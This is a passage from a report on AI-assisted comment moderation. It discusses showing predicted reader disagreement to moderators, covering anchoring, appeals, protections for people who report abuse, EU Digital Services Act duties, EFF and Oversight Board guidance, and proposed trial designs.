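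The drop in variety was largest, though still small, for the normal/abnormal labels, which are the closest to a value judgment. With six people per video, the study can't show whether the AI suppressed a few minority views. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge this, and that all their volunteers had university affiliations. The AI suggested single labels, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a predicted split.

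The most promising remedy is to ask for a first judgment before showing the prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites research suggesting that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. The panels that Koshy and colleagues designed already hide other moderators' votes until each person has voted. A site could do the same with predictions:

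1. The moderator reads the comment and its context, chooses a verdict and writes a one-line reason.
2. The software shows the predicted split and the main reasons on both sides.
3. The moderator keeps or changes the verdict, or asks for a panel.
4. The site records both verdicts, and uses only the first to measure disagreement or train models.

If the second step adds ten seconds per comment, a team that reviews 500 comments a day will spend another 83 minutes. The site could limit the step to comments predicted to be contested, but moderators would soon learn that the extra step means people are likely to disagree. Including some randomly chosen comments would make the step less revealing.

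Moderators can also decide in advance where to trust a model, instead of reacting to its prediction on every comment. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules. The system would report a comment if it contained one of the chosen words and the model classified it as toxic. The rules made the model's reports more precise. The combination also beat keyword rules without AI, but only when the model had been trained on similar comments.

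The news site's moderators could use this approach to let the model handle familiar insults but not jokes about refugees. They would still need to test the rules on real comments. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model in a Reddit community, the moderators there asked them to switch it off because it reported too many acceptable comments.

### Appeals, prejudice and people who report abuse

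Telling people that many readers would have kept their post up may encourage them to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a month, 100 of them contested, and 5% of removals are appealed, which makes 50 appeals. If showing how readers split raised the appeal rate on contested posts to 20%, there would be 65 appeals, 45 from the uncontested posts and 20 from the contested ones. That is 30% more work, but all the extra appeals would concern posts where a second look is easy to justify. A platform that hides the split to discourage appeals saves money by keeping people from learning that they have a reasonable case.

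Showing the percentage of readers who would object can also make prejudice look legitimate. If most readers dislike a dialect, "70% would object" looks like evidence against the person who used it. A warning label won't fix this if moderators treat the figure as a vote. The site should hide the figure wherever it has forbidden decisions based on popularity. Elsewhere, it should describe the figure as "what readers think" and keep it separate from the reason for the decision.

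People who report abuse may stop if they learn that most of their neighbours see nothing wrong with it, and the site could lose reports from the people it most needs to hear from. Its reply to a report should therefore leave out the split in opinion by default, and always for threats or targeted harassment. But withholding the figures can also discourage people. A former refugee might be relieved to learn that 80% of other former refugees also objected. The site could offer the figures to anyone who asks, with the shares for each group if they are reliable.

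### Reasons and the right to appeal

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a site that removes or restricts a post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the site relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and the user's options for challenging it. If the post broke the site's own terms, the statement must also name the term and explain why the post breaks it. A predicted split in human judgments can't replace this statement, but if a site removed a post because the predicted share of people who would judge it a violation exceeded a threshold, there is a good case that the share and the threshold are among the facts it relied on.

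Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it can use the system, and a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt, and the Act's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that may not count as an online platform. So the local news site may not be legally required to run such a system, though its users have the same reasons to want one. *Content Moderation by AI Systems* (Fischman-Afori, 2024) treats understandable reasons, human review and a hearing as matters of individual rights.

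In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, set out eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). EFF wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it for bias, and let users add context when they appeal. It also wants human moderators to decide those appeals promptly. Adding context matters most when people disagree because information is missing, since the writer may be the only person who can supply it.

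EFF also supports the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. A well-tested prediction that 98% of trained raters would agree could help a company meet that standard, but even an accurate prediction of 40% could not, because the company would know that its rule did not settle the case.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened an inquiry on October 1 that will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It expects language models to give users better explanations, but notes that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, all of which could apply to the bike-lock comment. It has invited public comments on six topics, including when to send cases to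 people, what to tell users, and how to handle appeals. None of the six mentions disagreement among readers, although a site's experience with such disagreement would be relevant to those three.

The Oversight Board's work shows that an institution can admit disagreement and still give a reasoned decision. In a 2024 case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite decisions on the same video. Meta's experts then decided it could stay up, and the Board agreed after considering the rules and past decisions.

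### A trial with moderators and users

No randomised experiment seems to have measured what moderators or users do after seeing a predicted split over a value judgment. Two trials could fill this gap.

The first study would ask moderators to judge comments that about a hundred readers had already judged. Each judgment would be randomly assigned to one of four displays: no prediction, a predicted verdict shown beforehand, a predicted split among readers shown beforehand, or the same split shown after the moderator had judged the comment. To measure anchoring, the researchers would sometimes change the split. For the same comment, half of the moderators might see "20% would object" and the other half "60%". The researchers would warn all moderators that some figures were wrong, and no decision would affect a real post.

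Suppose moderators remove 35% of comments labelled "20%" and 45% of the same comments labelled "60%". The anchoring effect is (45 − 35) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, where 0 means that the label has no effect on the removal rate and 1 means that the removal rate changes by as many points as the label. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 373 judgments for each version. The two displays that show splits, each with two versions, would need about 1,500 judgments in total, such as 30 from each of 50 moderators. The study would need somewhat more than this because one person's judgments tend to be alike. The researchers should also check whether moderators look for missing context, and whether those who see a split agree with one another more than those who see no prediction.

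The second trial would randomly give users either a reason alone or a reason with the split, and analyse people whose posts were removed separately from people who reported posts. It would measure whether users understood the rule, thought the process was fair, appealed successfully, and kept using the site. To detect a rise in appeals from 5% to 8%, it would need about 1,055 people in each group, so small sites would have to run it together. The trial should leave out threats and targeted harassment, and track whether members of targeted groups keep reporting abuse. If their reports fall, the sites should stop sending them the split even if other users like it.
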